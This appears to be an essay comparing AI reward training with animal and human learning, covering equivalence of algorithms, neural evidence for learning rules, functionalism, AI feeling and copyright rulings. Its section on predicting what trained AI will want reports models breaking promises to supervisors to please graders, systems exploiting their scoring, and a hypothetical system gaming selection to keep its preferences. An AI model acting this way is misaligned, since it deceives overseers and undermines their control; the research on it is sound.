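The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak equivalence from strong equivalence. Weak equivalence requires only that two systems produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires them to use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations, which Pylyshyn calls the architecture. Dawson's *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* illustrates weak equivalence with ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. Some people were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, although it only fitted their sentences into templates.

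Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when it receives those numbers, but returns 126 when it receives 6. One program that does this computes

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

For the numbers from 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the program returns n. For 6, the product is 120, so it returns 126. Another program computes the same product but adds 2n − n instead of n.

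Someone who tried only the numbers from 1 to 5 would think that the computer repeated its input. Trying 6 would correct this mistake. But they could not tell the two programs apart by trying more numbers, because both programs give the same answer for every number. The programs are only weakly equivalent, since one doubles the input along the way and the other does not.

Flanagan was willing to accept both programs as explanations of what the computer does. Buller objects that they make incompatible claims about the steps between input and output. Buller's objection is right when we compare learning rules. If we counted every rule with the same outputs as the same rule, any two learners that behaved alike would share a rule by definition, and we would have no reason to investigate whether they did.

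### Evidence from timing and errors

How long a system takes to answer can provide evidence about its algorithm even when its answers do not. Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* gives the example of a calculator that takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large and small numbers equally fast. These times are a clue to how it does each calculation. If it is especially fast at finding the logarithm of 1, it may have stored that answer in advance.

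The psychologist Saul Sternberg used timing to study how people search their memory. He showed people a list of one to six digits, then showed them a single digit and asked whether it had been on the list. Suppose people compare this digit with the remembered ones one at a time, and each comparison takes 40 milliseconds. If they stop when they find a match, a "yes" for a list of six takes 3.5 comparisons on average, or 140 milliseconds, while a "no" takes all six, or 240 milliseconds. If they always check the whole list, both answers take 240 milliseconds.

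A search that stops when it finds the digit and one that always checks the whole list give the same answers, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Sternberg found that response times for "yes" and "no" rose equally as the list grew, and that the digit's position in the list made no difference. This suggests that people kept checking after they had found the digit. Few engineers would have designed the search that way, which is a reason not to assume that the brain uses the most efficient method. The result is not conclusive, however, because a system that compared all the digits at once, but worked more slowly when there were more of them, could produce the same times.

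Buller raises the more general problem that an algorithm has no duration of its own. A fast machine and a slow one can run the same steps, so the number of steps can predict a person's response times only with some assumption about the brain. For the prediction to work, Buller argues, each kind of step must correspond to one kind of brain process. If the brain carried out the same comparison in several ways, some slower than others, a procedure with more steps might finish sooner than one with fewer. Strictly, the different processes would only have to take similar times, but we would still need to study the brain to find out whether they do.

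Buller also argues, correctly, that errors cannot help us choose between theories that match all of a person's behavior, because the errors are part of that behavior. But no existing model matches people on everything. Collins's analysis of mistakes was useful because the standard models had matched people's accuracy but not their choice of wrong answers.

Asking people how they solved a problem is a less reliable way to discover the steps they took. Buller describes experiments in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people often failed to report what had influenced their answers. People who had only read a description of the experiment predicted the same influences that the participants reported, so the participants may have been making plausible guesses rather than observing their own thinking. Other psychologists have disputed this, especially for problems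 that people work through deliberately.

### Changing beliefs and goals

Pylyshyn also proposed changing what a system believes or wants to see whether its behavior changes in a way that makes sense given the new belief or goal. If it does, the behavior is "cognitively penetrable" and depends on what the system represents as well as on how it is built.

Pylyshyn imagines a box that sends out electrical pulses. A double pulse usually comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer pattern. We could easily build a machine that did the same, but building it would teach us almost nothing about the box. The box is sending English words in Morse code, in which a single pulse is *e*, a double pulse is *i* and the longer pattern is *c*. The regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent French or German words, the regularity would disappear,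 even with the same wiring.

Pylyshyn applies this reasoning to mental images. When people picture a map and move their attention from one place on it to another, they take longer if the places are farther apart. Many researchers concluded that mental images contain something like real distances. But people also know that greater distances take longer to cross, and they may be imagining the crossing accordingly. To separate the two explanations, Pylyshyn suggests asking people to imagine a light going off in one place and another coming on elsewhere, so that nothing has to cross the map. If distance then no longer matters, the delay came from the task and not from how the mind stores images.

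To use this test on learning, an experimenter would change what the learner knows or needs without further training, as Robinson and Berridge did when they made rats crave salt. With people, an experimenter could reward them for responding to a tone, then announce that the response will no longer earn anything. With a language model trained by reward, the announcement would go in the prompt. If people stopped responding at once but the model continued, the two responses would depend on different things, even if both had taken equally long to learn. If both stopped, we would learn less, because an instruction might override a trained response however it was learned.

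### Matching a model to the parts of a mechanism

Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a mathematical model explains how a neural system works, rather than merely redescribing it, only if it maps onto the system's mechanism. The model's variables must correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts.

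The second-order models of traffic met only half of this requirement. Their pressure-like term corresponded to drivers' anticipation, but the models let cars push the cars ahead of them, a dependency that did not correspond to the causes of drivers' behavior.

Some philosophers think Kaplan and Craver ask for too much. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, describes resistance from people who hold that mathematical models can explain how neural systems behave without referring to the underlying mechanisms. Kaplan and Craver also claim that a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant details. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, defends computational explanation as a distinct kind of explanation that can work with "minimal" models, which omit most of the detail.

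More detail does not always make a better explanation. Lighthill and Whitham's theory explains why floods and traffic both have waves. Adding drivers' reaction times would improve its account of traffic but obscure what traffic has in common with floods. But a claim that two systems share a mechanism is a claim about their parts, so those parts have to be identified. Someone who says that an animal and an AI system both follow the Rescorla-Wagner rule has to find an expectation and a prediction error in each, though not a counterpart in the computer for every molecule in a nerve cell.

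How much detail we need therefore depends on the level of the claim. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend stating the level explicitly, and give the example of a language model that completes sentences. At the computational level, the claim might be that the model's sentences are grammatical. At the algorithmic level, it might be that the model finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and chooses the matching verb. At the level of implementation, researchers would identify the units that encode whether the subject is singular or plural. Evidence that the sentences are grammatical doesn't establish either of the more detailed claims.

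### Functional and structural models

In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, Donvito and Lieto (2026) distinguish functional models from structural ones. A functional model reproduces what a natural system does, while a structural model also has internal workings that its designers constrained to resemble those of the natural system. No model can be completely structural. As Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked in 1945, the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Donvito and Lieto therefore treat the distinction as a matter of degree.

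To measure how structural a model is, they list the mechanisms that a psychological theory requires, give the model 1 for each mechanism it has and 0 for each it lacks, and take a weighted average. One theory of analogy, for example, requires each element of one situation to correspond to at most one element of the other. In a comparison of electric current with people moving through a subway, a resistor might correspond to a barrier, but not to both a barrier and a staircase. A model with three of four equally weighted mechanisms would score 0.75. Da Pelo and colleagues scored the structure of Centaur, the model of human choices, in a similar way.

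Such scores make clear what someone means by "humanlike", but they measure agreement with a theory about people, and the theory may be wrong. Collins's results, for example, cast doubt on the theory of learning behind Centaur's score. Donvito and Lieto reduce this risk by testing each model against two theories.

Donvito and Lieto classify language models and the Go program AlphaGo as functional. They also place current deep networks toward the functional end of the scale, partly because they learn by methods such as backpropagation, which many researchers consider biologically implausible. This is a reason to doubt that the networks *learn* as brains do, but a weaker reason to think that, once trained, they work differently from brains.

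### Identifying a learning rule from recordings

We cannot read an animal's learning rule directly, as we can read the code of a training program, but the rule might leave recognizable traces in the animal's brain activity. Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, using artificial networks whose learning rules they already knew.

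Researchers trained 1,056 networks that differed in design, task and settings. Some learned to recognize objects in photographs and others to classify sounds. Each network used one of four learning rules. Two were common forms of backpropagation that differ mainly in how they set the size of each change. The third sent corrections back through fixed random connections, and the fourth used feedback connections that changed during learning.

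As the networks trained, Nayebi and colleagues recorded summary statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of its connection strengths and of its units' activity. They trained programs called classifiers to identify which learning rule had produced each record, using three quarters of the records for training and the rest for testing. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, but the best classifier hardly ever confused one rule with another. It did nearly as well on network designs that were not in its training data, but worse on some new types of task.

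Test scores could not have replaced these records, because one form of backpropagation and the rule with changing feedback connections reached similar accuracy on photographs. The classifier easily distinguished the two using the records.

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the cells in a brain, and their measurements are noisy. Nayebi and colleagues imitated these problems by sampling a few units and adding noise. Connection strengths then became a poor guide to the learning rule, but activity remained useful. Measurements spread throughout training were also better than the same number taken close together. They suggest that recording several hundred cells repeatedly throughout learning could be enough to identify the learning rule. Recordings made only after learning may not be enough, since earlier work found that the average activity of visual cortex in adult monkeys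 could not separate many types of learning rule.

This method would be harder to apply to a real brain. The researchers trained the classifier on networks whose learning rules they already knew, and nobody has a set of brains with known rules. The classifier's output was also limited to four rules, so it would assign one of them even to an animal that used a fifth. None of the four rules learned from reward, so the study leaves open whether recordings can distinguish reward-based learning from error correction.

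### A test with a brain-machine interface

*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray, 2022) proposes a way to tell learning rules apart. A brain-machine interface records the activity of cells in, for example, a monkey's motor cortex and uses it to move a cursor on a screen. The experimenter chooses the formula that converts activity into movement and can change it at any time. After a change, the monkey has to learn to control the cursor again.

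A supervised learner would use the cursor's error to calculate how each cell should change. To do this, it needs an estimate of how each cell affects the cursor, and that estimate will be partly wrong after the experimenter changes the formula. A reinforcement learner doesn't need this estimate, because its cells' activity varies at random and it strengthens the variations that led to more reward than usual. The reinforcement learning rule that Portes and colleagues used is closely related to REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method.

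Suppose two cells, A and B, used to push the cursor to the right equally, but under the new formula only A does. The cursor now stops one unit short of the target. A supervised learner that still relies on the old formula increases the activity of both cells equally, so by the time the cursor reaches the target, both have risen by 1. For a reinforcement learner, changes in B don't affect the reward, so on average only A rises. The cursor reaches the target in both cases, but B's activity shows which rule the learner used.

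Portes and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks that learned to move a cursor to one of four targets. They changed the formula, trained identical copies of each network with the two rules, and compared the change in activity with what each rule predicted. The comparison identified the correct rule under a wide range of conditions, even when they had to infer the supervised learner's internal estimate of the formula from its earlier activity, as they would with a real animal. It failed when that estimate was already close to the new formula, because both rules then changed the activity in nearly the same direction. Strong feedback about the cursor's position could also make a reinforcement learner look like a supervised one.

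The method detects the effect of a wrong estimate. Ordinary backpropagation uses the exact strengths of the later connections, so a supervised learner that used it would be hard to distinguish from a reinforcement learner. Portes and colleagues consider it implausible that a brain could have a perfect estimate immediately after the formula changes, and their method depends on this assumption. They tested the method only in simulations, and they warn that a real experiment might need long recordings from many cells and that a brain may learn in several ways at once.

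### Prediction errors inside a language model

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and change any of them. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, used this access to study in-context learning in Meta's Llama 3 70B. They investigated whether the model computes something like a temporal-difference error as it adapts to rewards described in its prompt.

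In Demircan and colleagues' main task, the model chose left or right twice in each round. The first choice led to one of two states, named after an apple and an orange, but only the second choice could bring a reward. To make a good first choice, the model had to take the later reward into account. The researchers ran the task 100 times, with 30 rounds each time, and made the choices in the first seven rounds at random so that the model would see a variety of results. The model often learned the best choices, although a smaller version of Llama did no better than chance.

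Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that stores a value for each action in each state, predicted the model's choices best. A version that ignored later rewards, equivalent to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, did slightly worse. A method that only repeated earlier choices did worse than guessing.

Demircan and colleagues looked inside Llama to find out whether a similar calculation took place there. Each of the model's 80 blocks of layers passes on 8,192 numbers for each token, and a single concept may involve many of them. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of the Q-learning model. The feature's activity jumped when the rewards or the routes between states changed unexpectedly.

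They then set this feature to zero before each choice. Llama did significantly worse at the task, and its choices became less like those of a Q-learner. When they instead zeroed the feature in the same block that correlated least with the error, Llama's choices did not become less like a Q-learner's. Forcing the error-like feature to a strongly negative value also weakened later features that tracked values and errors.

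Two other tasks gave similar results. In one, Llama predicted the moves of separate programs learning to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid. Switching off four features that closely tracked the programs' temporal-difference errors made its predictions much worse, while switching off four unrelated features made little difference.

The other task involved no rewards. Llama read a sequence of names from a random walk around a network of 15 points and predicted the next name. Its features matched the errors of a temporal-difference method that learns which points will come up later (a correlation of 0.60). They matched simple surprise at the next point much less closely (0.18). Switching off one of the error-like features reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The higher figure was close to the best possible, since nobody can fully predict a random walk.

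These experiments indicate that Llama computed signals resembling temporal-difference errors while it adapted to information in its prompt, and that its performance partly depended on those signals. Finding such a signal and intervening on it provides better evidence of a particular algorithm than a match in behavior alone.

Llama's weights stayed fixed throughout the experiments, and the rewards were only text in the prompt, so the results do not show that reward training uses temporal-difference errors. According to Demircan and colleagues, the model had learned to use such errors just from predicting text.

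The evidence about in-context learning also has limits. A correlation of 0.58 means the feature accounted for about a third of the variation in the error, and Demircan and colleagues selected it as the best match from many features. They trained separate autoencoders for each task, so they do not know whether the same features would appear in other tasks. They examined the internal activity of only one language model, and do not know which computations produce the signals.

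Switching off a feature can show that the model needs it, but not that it works as a prediction error. A stronger test would copy Steinberg and colleagues' experiment, in which stimulating dopamine neurons overcame blocking in rats. The prompt would describe a tone that reliably predicts a reward, then add a light alongside the tone. The experimenter would increase the error-like feature whenever the expected reward arrived. If the feature works as a prediction error, the model should learn that the light predicts the reward.

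### Misleading results from damaged parts

Experiments that damage part of a system are easy to misinterpret. If you cut the wire to a calculator's display, the calculator will fail every test, but the wire does not do arithmetic. If a fault affects only square roots, the broken part may calculate them, or it may just store a number that the calculation needs. Comparing the effect with that of damaging an unrelated part, as Demircan and colleagues did, makes some of these mistakes less likely. The evidence is more convincing if researchers correctly predict that an intervention will make the system learn something it otherwise would not, because accidental damage seldom improves learning in one particular way.

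A complete list of parts may not be enough either. He and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map alone could not explain how its nervous system produces its behavior. Researchers also need to know what the parts do and how they affect each other.

### Five requirements

Anyone who claims that reward training and conditioning share a mechanism should make the claim as specific as possible. For example, they might claim that rats and a language model trained with a critic both learn in proportion to the difference between the reward they receive and the reward they have learned to expect. They would then have to name the critic as part of the learner, since it holds the expectation.

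A specific claim can lead to surprising predictions. Suppose a tone and a light have each come before food so often that each has a strength of 1 under the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The experimenter then presents them together, followed by the usual amount of food. The expected reward is 2 but the actual reward is 1, so the error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.3, both strengths fall to 0.7 after one trial and later settle at 0.5. The learner's response to each signal should weaken, even though every trial ended in a reward. For the language model, the signals could be two phrases in the prompt that each indicate that a certain answer will earn a reward. Simply strengthening whatever earned a reward would not produce this decline, so finding it in both learners would be useful evidence.

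| Requirement | Test on reward training and conditioning | Result that would count against a shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| State the level | Write the claim as a formula, name the training method, and check whether the formula fits both learners as the reward becomes expected. | The formula fits only one learner, or the claim fits both only when it is vague enough to fit Michie's matchboxes too. |
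| Name the corresponding parts | Identify what carries the reward, the expectation and the error in the animal and in the AI system. Record these parts during learning, and use each set of recordings to predict the other. | One learner has no part that does a job the formula requires, or the recordings predict each other in only one direction. |
| Predict a new effect | Train two signals separately, then present them together with the usual reward. Predict in advance how far the response to each will fall. | The responses fall in one learner but not in the other. |
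| Show that matching interventions have matching effects | Add a new signal to one that already predicts the reward. Raise the error when the reward arrives, by stimulating dopamine neurons in the animal and by changing the number in the training program. | Only one learner comes to respond to the new signal. |
| Rule out named rivals | Compare the formula with ANCCR, and with Collins's combination of habit and working memory, where their predictions differ. For example, vary the time between rewards or examine repeated mistakes. | A rival predicts the animal's learning better, while the formula still describes the AI system's training. |

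## Which conclusions need a shared mechanism, and which do not?

Few comparisons of AI and human learning could meet all five requirements, but many conclusions do not need a shared mechanism. For example, we might predict that a language model rewarded for passing software tests will learn to cheat if cheating is easier than writing good code. We might also predict that a dog that gets a biscuit whenever it limps will start to limp when it isn't hurt. Both predictions depend only on the feedback claim, that the learner comes to repeat what was rewarded, so the comparison of a river and a highway gives us no reason to doubt them.

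Whether a difference in mechanism matters depends on what someone wants to conclude, so such differences don't justify rejecting every comparison with human learning.

### Functionalism and multiple realizability

A philosopher might answer the objection by defining learning by what it does. Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. On this view, pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that makes a creature try to escape, whatever the creature is made of. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that mammals, reptiles and mollusks have different brains but might all feel pain. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the thesis that different physical mechanisms can carry out the same function.

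Turing made a related point in 1950. He noted that brains and modern computers both use electricity, but that Charles Babbage had designed an entirely mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. He concluded that the shared use of electricity was unimportant and recommended looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead.

If learning from reward just means changing in ways that bring more reward, then rats, language models and Michie's matchboxes all do it, even though they work differently. In that sense they belong to the same kind, just as a spring trap and a glue trap are both mousetraps.

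This is a reasonable way to use the word "learning", but it supports few further conclusions. If you know only that something is a mousetrap, you can expect it to catch mice, but you don't know whether the mice will survive. Similarly, if you know only that a system learns from reward, you can't predict what it will do when the rewards stop. A rat gradually stops pressing the lever, while a model trained only by GRPO keeps giving the same answer.

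Some functionalists think membership in a kind can tell us more. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the example of money. Economists can state laws about payments that hold for coins, banknotes and checks, although these have nothing physical in common that would explain the laws. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim replied with the example of jade, a name that covers two different minerals. Tests on one give little reason to expect the same results from the other.

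Both examples are sound because they involve different kinds of conclusions. Some facts follow from the function itself and hold for every mechanism that performs it. Floods and traffic both have waves because both have a conserved flow that depends on density. Other facts, such as how quickly a driver reacts, depend on the mechanism. A functionalist who wants to apply a finding about rats to language models has to show that the finding follows from the function.

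### Doubts about multiple realizability

In 1999 the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that psychological functions are more closely tied to brain mechanisms than Putnam had thought. They noted that neuroscientists study rats and monkeys partly to learn about people, which would make little sense if each species performed the same functions in unrelated ways.

This is a good argument about mammals but a weaker one about computers. As Cao and Yamins warned, species may share a solution because they inherited it rather than because the task requires it. Better evidence would come from systems that acquired an ability independently, as birds and bats acquired flight. AI systems are one example, though an imperfect one because their designs are borrowed.

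Bechtel and Mundale also complained that philosophers describe psychological states coarsely and brain states finely. Philosophers may count hunger in a person and hunger in an octopus as the same state, although the two look for food in different ways, while treating any difference between their brains as important. If we described behavior and brains in equal detail, we would find differences in both. Similarly, rats and models trained by GRPO look alike when we say only that they learn from reward, but a description that covers extinction and spontaneous recovery shows differences in their behavior as well as their mechanisms.

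The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realization is as common as functionalists think, because many physical differences don't affect how a thing does its job. A steel corkscrew and an aluminum one of the same design pull corks the same way. By this standard, running a training program on another company's chips does not create a second mechanism of learning. But the expected reward comes from a different source in GRPO than in rats, and this difference does count, because it affects what each learns.

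### A modest associationism

In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) asks what we could conclude about human learning if AI systems proved to be useful models of it. Associationists hold that people and animals learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. Rothschild argues that the success of AI supports a modest form of associationism at Marr's computational level. This form doesn't require the brain to use backpropagation or to contain anything like the networks in current language models.

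The argument starts from the claim that most successful AI systems depend on supervised learning, even when nobody labels the data. In text prediction, the correct answer is the next word. In temporal-difference learning, the program's own later predictions serve as the correct answers. Engineers train an image generator by adding random noise to a picture and having the network predict that noise, so the noise they added is the correct answer. Rothschild thinks that finding these ways to create correct answers was as important to AI's success as faster hardware and more data, which people often credit.

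Rothschild sees two similarities between AI training and associationism. Engineers use the same basic procedure to train systems for vision, language and games, much as Thorndike and Skinner hoped to explain most learning with one or two processes. The procedure also makes many small corrections in response to errors, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does.

AI has also weakened an old argument against associationism. In 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" to think neural networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild considers that claim no longer plausible. One working system is enough to refute the claim that a kind of learning can never produce some ability, even if the system doesn't work like a person. But the system may have had advantages that a person lacks. A network that learned language from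 trillions of words doesn't show that the same kind of learning would be enough for a child, who hears far fewer.

To conclude that people learn this way, we would need evidence about people. Rothschild agrees, and mentions the dopamine recordings and the theory that brains continually predict what they will sense and correct their mistakes. Collins's model of human choices is less favorable evidence, because its slow process is gradual and associative but does not correct errors. It strengthens wrong responses as well as right ones.

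Rothschild's account also fits some AI systems better than others. A program with a critic learns to predict reward, as the account requires, but GRPO doesn't train a model to predict reward. We could still call GRPO supervised, because it makes successful answers more likely, much as if they had been labeled correct. But Rothschild warns that almost any learning problem can be called supervised in some trivial sense, and calling GRPO supervised comes close to that.

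Rothschild limits the conclusion in other ways. Training may be associative, but a trained model that works through a problem step by step does something more like reasoning. The network's design also matters. For example, engineers build many image-recognition networks to process every small area of a picture in the same way, a structure based on the mammalian brain. Humans and AI systems could also share a learning process even if humans have inborn help in learning about numbers, space or other people.

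With these limits, Crair's claim that AI and animals share associative mechanisms could be defended as a functional description. Reasoning from AI to people is still risky. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes a bias toward believing that human thought works like a language model, which can arise because people and models produce similar sentences. Inferring that they think alike from those sentences alone would be another case of affirming the consequent.

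### Competence without a human mechanism

The opposite mistake is to deny that a system has an ability because it doesn't work as a person does. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call this "mechanistic chauvinism". They argue that if a model learns a general method of addition that works for new numbers, it is competent at addition, even if its method differs from the one people use.

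A model that had only memorized sums would not be competent at addition. A table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 would have 10,000 entries, but it would be no help with 345 + 678 because it doesn't generalize. A person who had only memorized the same sums would have the same problem. So to judge a system's competence, we need to know something about its mechanism, but not whether humans share it.

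Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought is the only proper standard, since it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learn from human text. They accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. If we made human biology part of the definition of an ability, no computer could have that ability, and no experiment could test whether it did.

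They also warn against treating every failure as evidence of a lack of competence. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

This qualifies the earlier conclusion about failures to match, which are strong evidence of a difference only if the two systems took the test under comparable conditions. Millière and Rathkopf report that some networks learned a general method for addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, but answers they had memorized earlier in training still interfered with it on new problems. A low score could therefore hide a competence that researchers would find by looking inside the network.

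We can conclude that Wasserman's pigeons can recognize cancer in medical images without knowing whether they do it the way doctors do. But if a doctor would also notice a disease the pigeons had never been trained on, we would need evidence that the pigeons used similar knowledge before concluding that they would notice it too.

### Predicting what a trained AI will want

AI safety researchers disagree about whether training with reward will produce systems that want reward. A system that wanted reward might behave well only when it expected someone to score its work, or might try to take control of the scoring.

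Researchers who think of training as selecting behaviors do not expect this to be the usual result. If a robot earns reward by putting trash in a can while processing information about the trash, training should strengthen its tendency to recognize trash and pick it up. They also point out that many people know cocaine would be intensely rewarding but avoid it, partly because they don't want to become someone who cares about little else.

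Critics reply that people are weak evidence because they don't seem to be purely reinforcement learners. The fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed, for example, may not come entirely from reward. A defender can answer that reinforcement learning programs also have other parts, such as a model of the world trained by prediction. This is a fair point about what counts as a reinforcement learner, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the other parts of the human brain might be what keeps people from pursuing reward, and an AI system might not have them.

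The comparison with drugs also depends on the learning rule. Suppose an AI system wants to pick raspberries and wants to keep this preference, but knows it will earn more reward for picking blueberries.

- If reward strengthens whatever desire led to an action, picking blueberries could make the system start to want them. It should therefore avoid blueberries, as a person avoids cocaine.
- If training keeps or discards whole systems according to their scores, a system that picks raspberries will be replaced. It should therefore pick blueberries, so that it survives with its preference for raspberries intact.

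The human example supports only the prediction that the system will avoid blueberries. To apply the example to AI, we would have to show that training changes a model's desires the way experience changes a person's, which is a version of the rule claim. Showing that models and people both improve through feedback would not be enough.

The idea of raising an AI like a child requires a different similarity, between the AI's motivations and a child's. Suppose engineers put a chess program in a robot and gave the robot to a loving family. It might wander around until it found a chessboard and then play against itself for ten years. Living in a kind home would not have given it anything like a childhood. Children play with one another largely because they want to, and they learn from their families partly because they already care about food, comfort and company.

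A program trained to predict a video of family life would learn more, but it would say "I'm hungry" when people in the video usually say it, not when it needed power. Engineers could try to design a system that benefits from cooperating with others, and it might acquire some social habits as a result. But they would then be supplying motives as well as an upbringing. Anyone who predicts that a kind upbringing will make an AI kind has to explain why the AI would respond to kindness as a child does.

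Researchers can also study what AI systems pursue without comparing them with people. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether language models try to please their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. This is hard to test because a model that follows its developers' wishes behaves the same as one that follows the grader's preferences whenever those wishes and preferences agree.

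The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model had learned about each. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

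Describing both sets of preferences was important. When the documents described only one party's in early trials, models sometimes inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. A model might then have followed the grader's preference because it inferred that its users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

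| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 programming evaluations about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied. The models' preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

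These results are evidence against the view that reward training will not lead models to pursue reward. One defender of that view had conceded in 2025 that language models learn about reward from text before their reward training begins, so the training could strengthen reasoning about reward. The results come from a few kinds of task and from versions of o3 without safety training, so they do not show that every model trained with reward will pursue it. They also do not show whether a model treats the grader's approval as a goal in itself or as a means to something else.

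Højmark and colleagues also cite research by Anthropic reporting that Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. Weakening the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. These results depend on the model's own mechanism, so they would hold even if people learned in an entirely different way.

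### Does reward feel like anything?

People describe food as pleasant and electric shocks as painful, and trainers use both to change behavior. If rewards of +1 and −1 have effects on an AI system similar to those of food and shocks, one might infer that the system feels pleasure and pain.

Functionalists argue that a difference in materials doesn't rule out feeling. Putnam thought it wrong to assume that aliens or robots could not feel pain just because they lacked human chemistry. Suppose a trained network had a state that arose when things went badly, drew the system's attention away from other tasks, affected many of its decisions and led it to look for relief. A functionalist would have some reason to call this state suffering. Demircan and colleagues' work on Llama suggests that networks can develop internal signals for results that are better or worse than expected, although those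 signals had a much narrower role than pain does.

One argument that low rewards don't make a model suffer is that a reward signal does very little. In Michie's matchbox machine, an operator removed beads after a bad result, but nobody thinks the matchboxes suffered. In GRPO, the model never receives its score as input, so a low score doesn't interrupt it or make it try to escape.

Rewarding correct answers and punishing wrong ones can produce the same update. In the earlier GRPO example, one correct answer scored 1 and three wrong ones scored 0, which gave advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. If the correct answer instead scores 0 and the wrong ones score −1, the average is −0.75, but the advantages are the same, and so is the update. So we cannot tell whether training is pleasant or painful from whether the developers used positive or negative numbers.

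Advantages can still be positive or negative, but this does not show that they are felt as good or bad, because even in animals a prediction error is not the same as pleasure. Schultz and colleagues' monkeys showed no burst of dopamine when juice arrived as expected, but that is no reason to think the juice had stopped tasting good. A match between the formulas for reward learning would therefore leave open whether AI systems feel anything.

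Other opponents reject functionalism itself. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a mind need not have a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. If feeling depends on biological processes, an AI system would need those processes, not just states with the same causes and effects. A functionalist would reply that a simulated calculation is a calculation, and that minds may be more like calculations than like rain.

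Functionalists and people who share Searle's view disagree about whether feeling depends on what a state does or on what it is made of, and experiments on learning rules won't settle this. But neither side can infer that a system has feelings just because it learns from reward. A functionalist should look for states in the trained network that do most of what pleasure and pain do in animals. Someone who shares Searle's view would also want to know whether the physical system could produce feelings.

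### Learning from books and copyright

A person can read a novel, learn from it and write another without asking the author's permission. Some people argue that training a language model on books should be lawful for the same reason. In the United States, the legal question is usually whether the copying involved in training is fair use, which does not require permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used and the effect on its market.

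In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California compared AI training with human learning. Three authors had sued Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of pirated books. According to a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), they argued that training a model on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to prevent it. Judge William Alsup answered that authors have no right to stop people from learning from their work. He wrote, "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts."

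Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the case settled that August for about $1.5 billion.

Alsup also used the comparison to dismiss the authors' worry about competition. Fortune's *AI training is fair use* (2025) reports that he likened this worry to a fear that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*, objecting that teaching children to write is very different from creating a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time.

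Chhabria still ruled for Meta. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found that Meta's use of the books was highly transformative, meaning it served a new purpose, and that the thirteen authors had given no evidence of harm to their market. The two judges disagreed about whether training a model is like teaching a child, but both ruled that the training in their cases was fair use.

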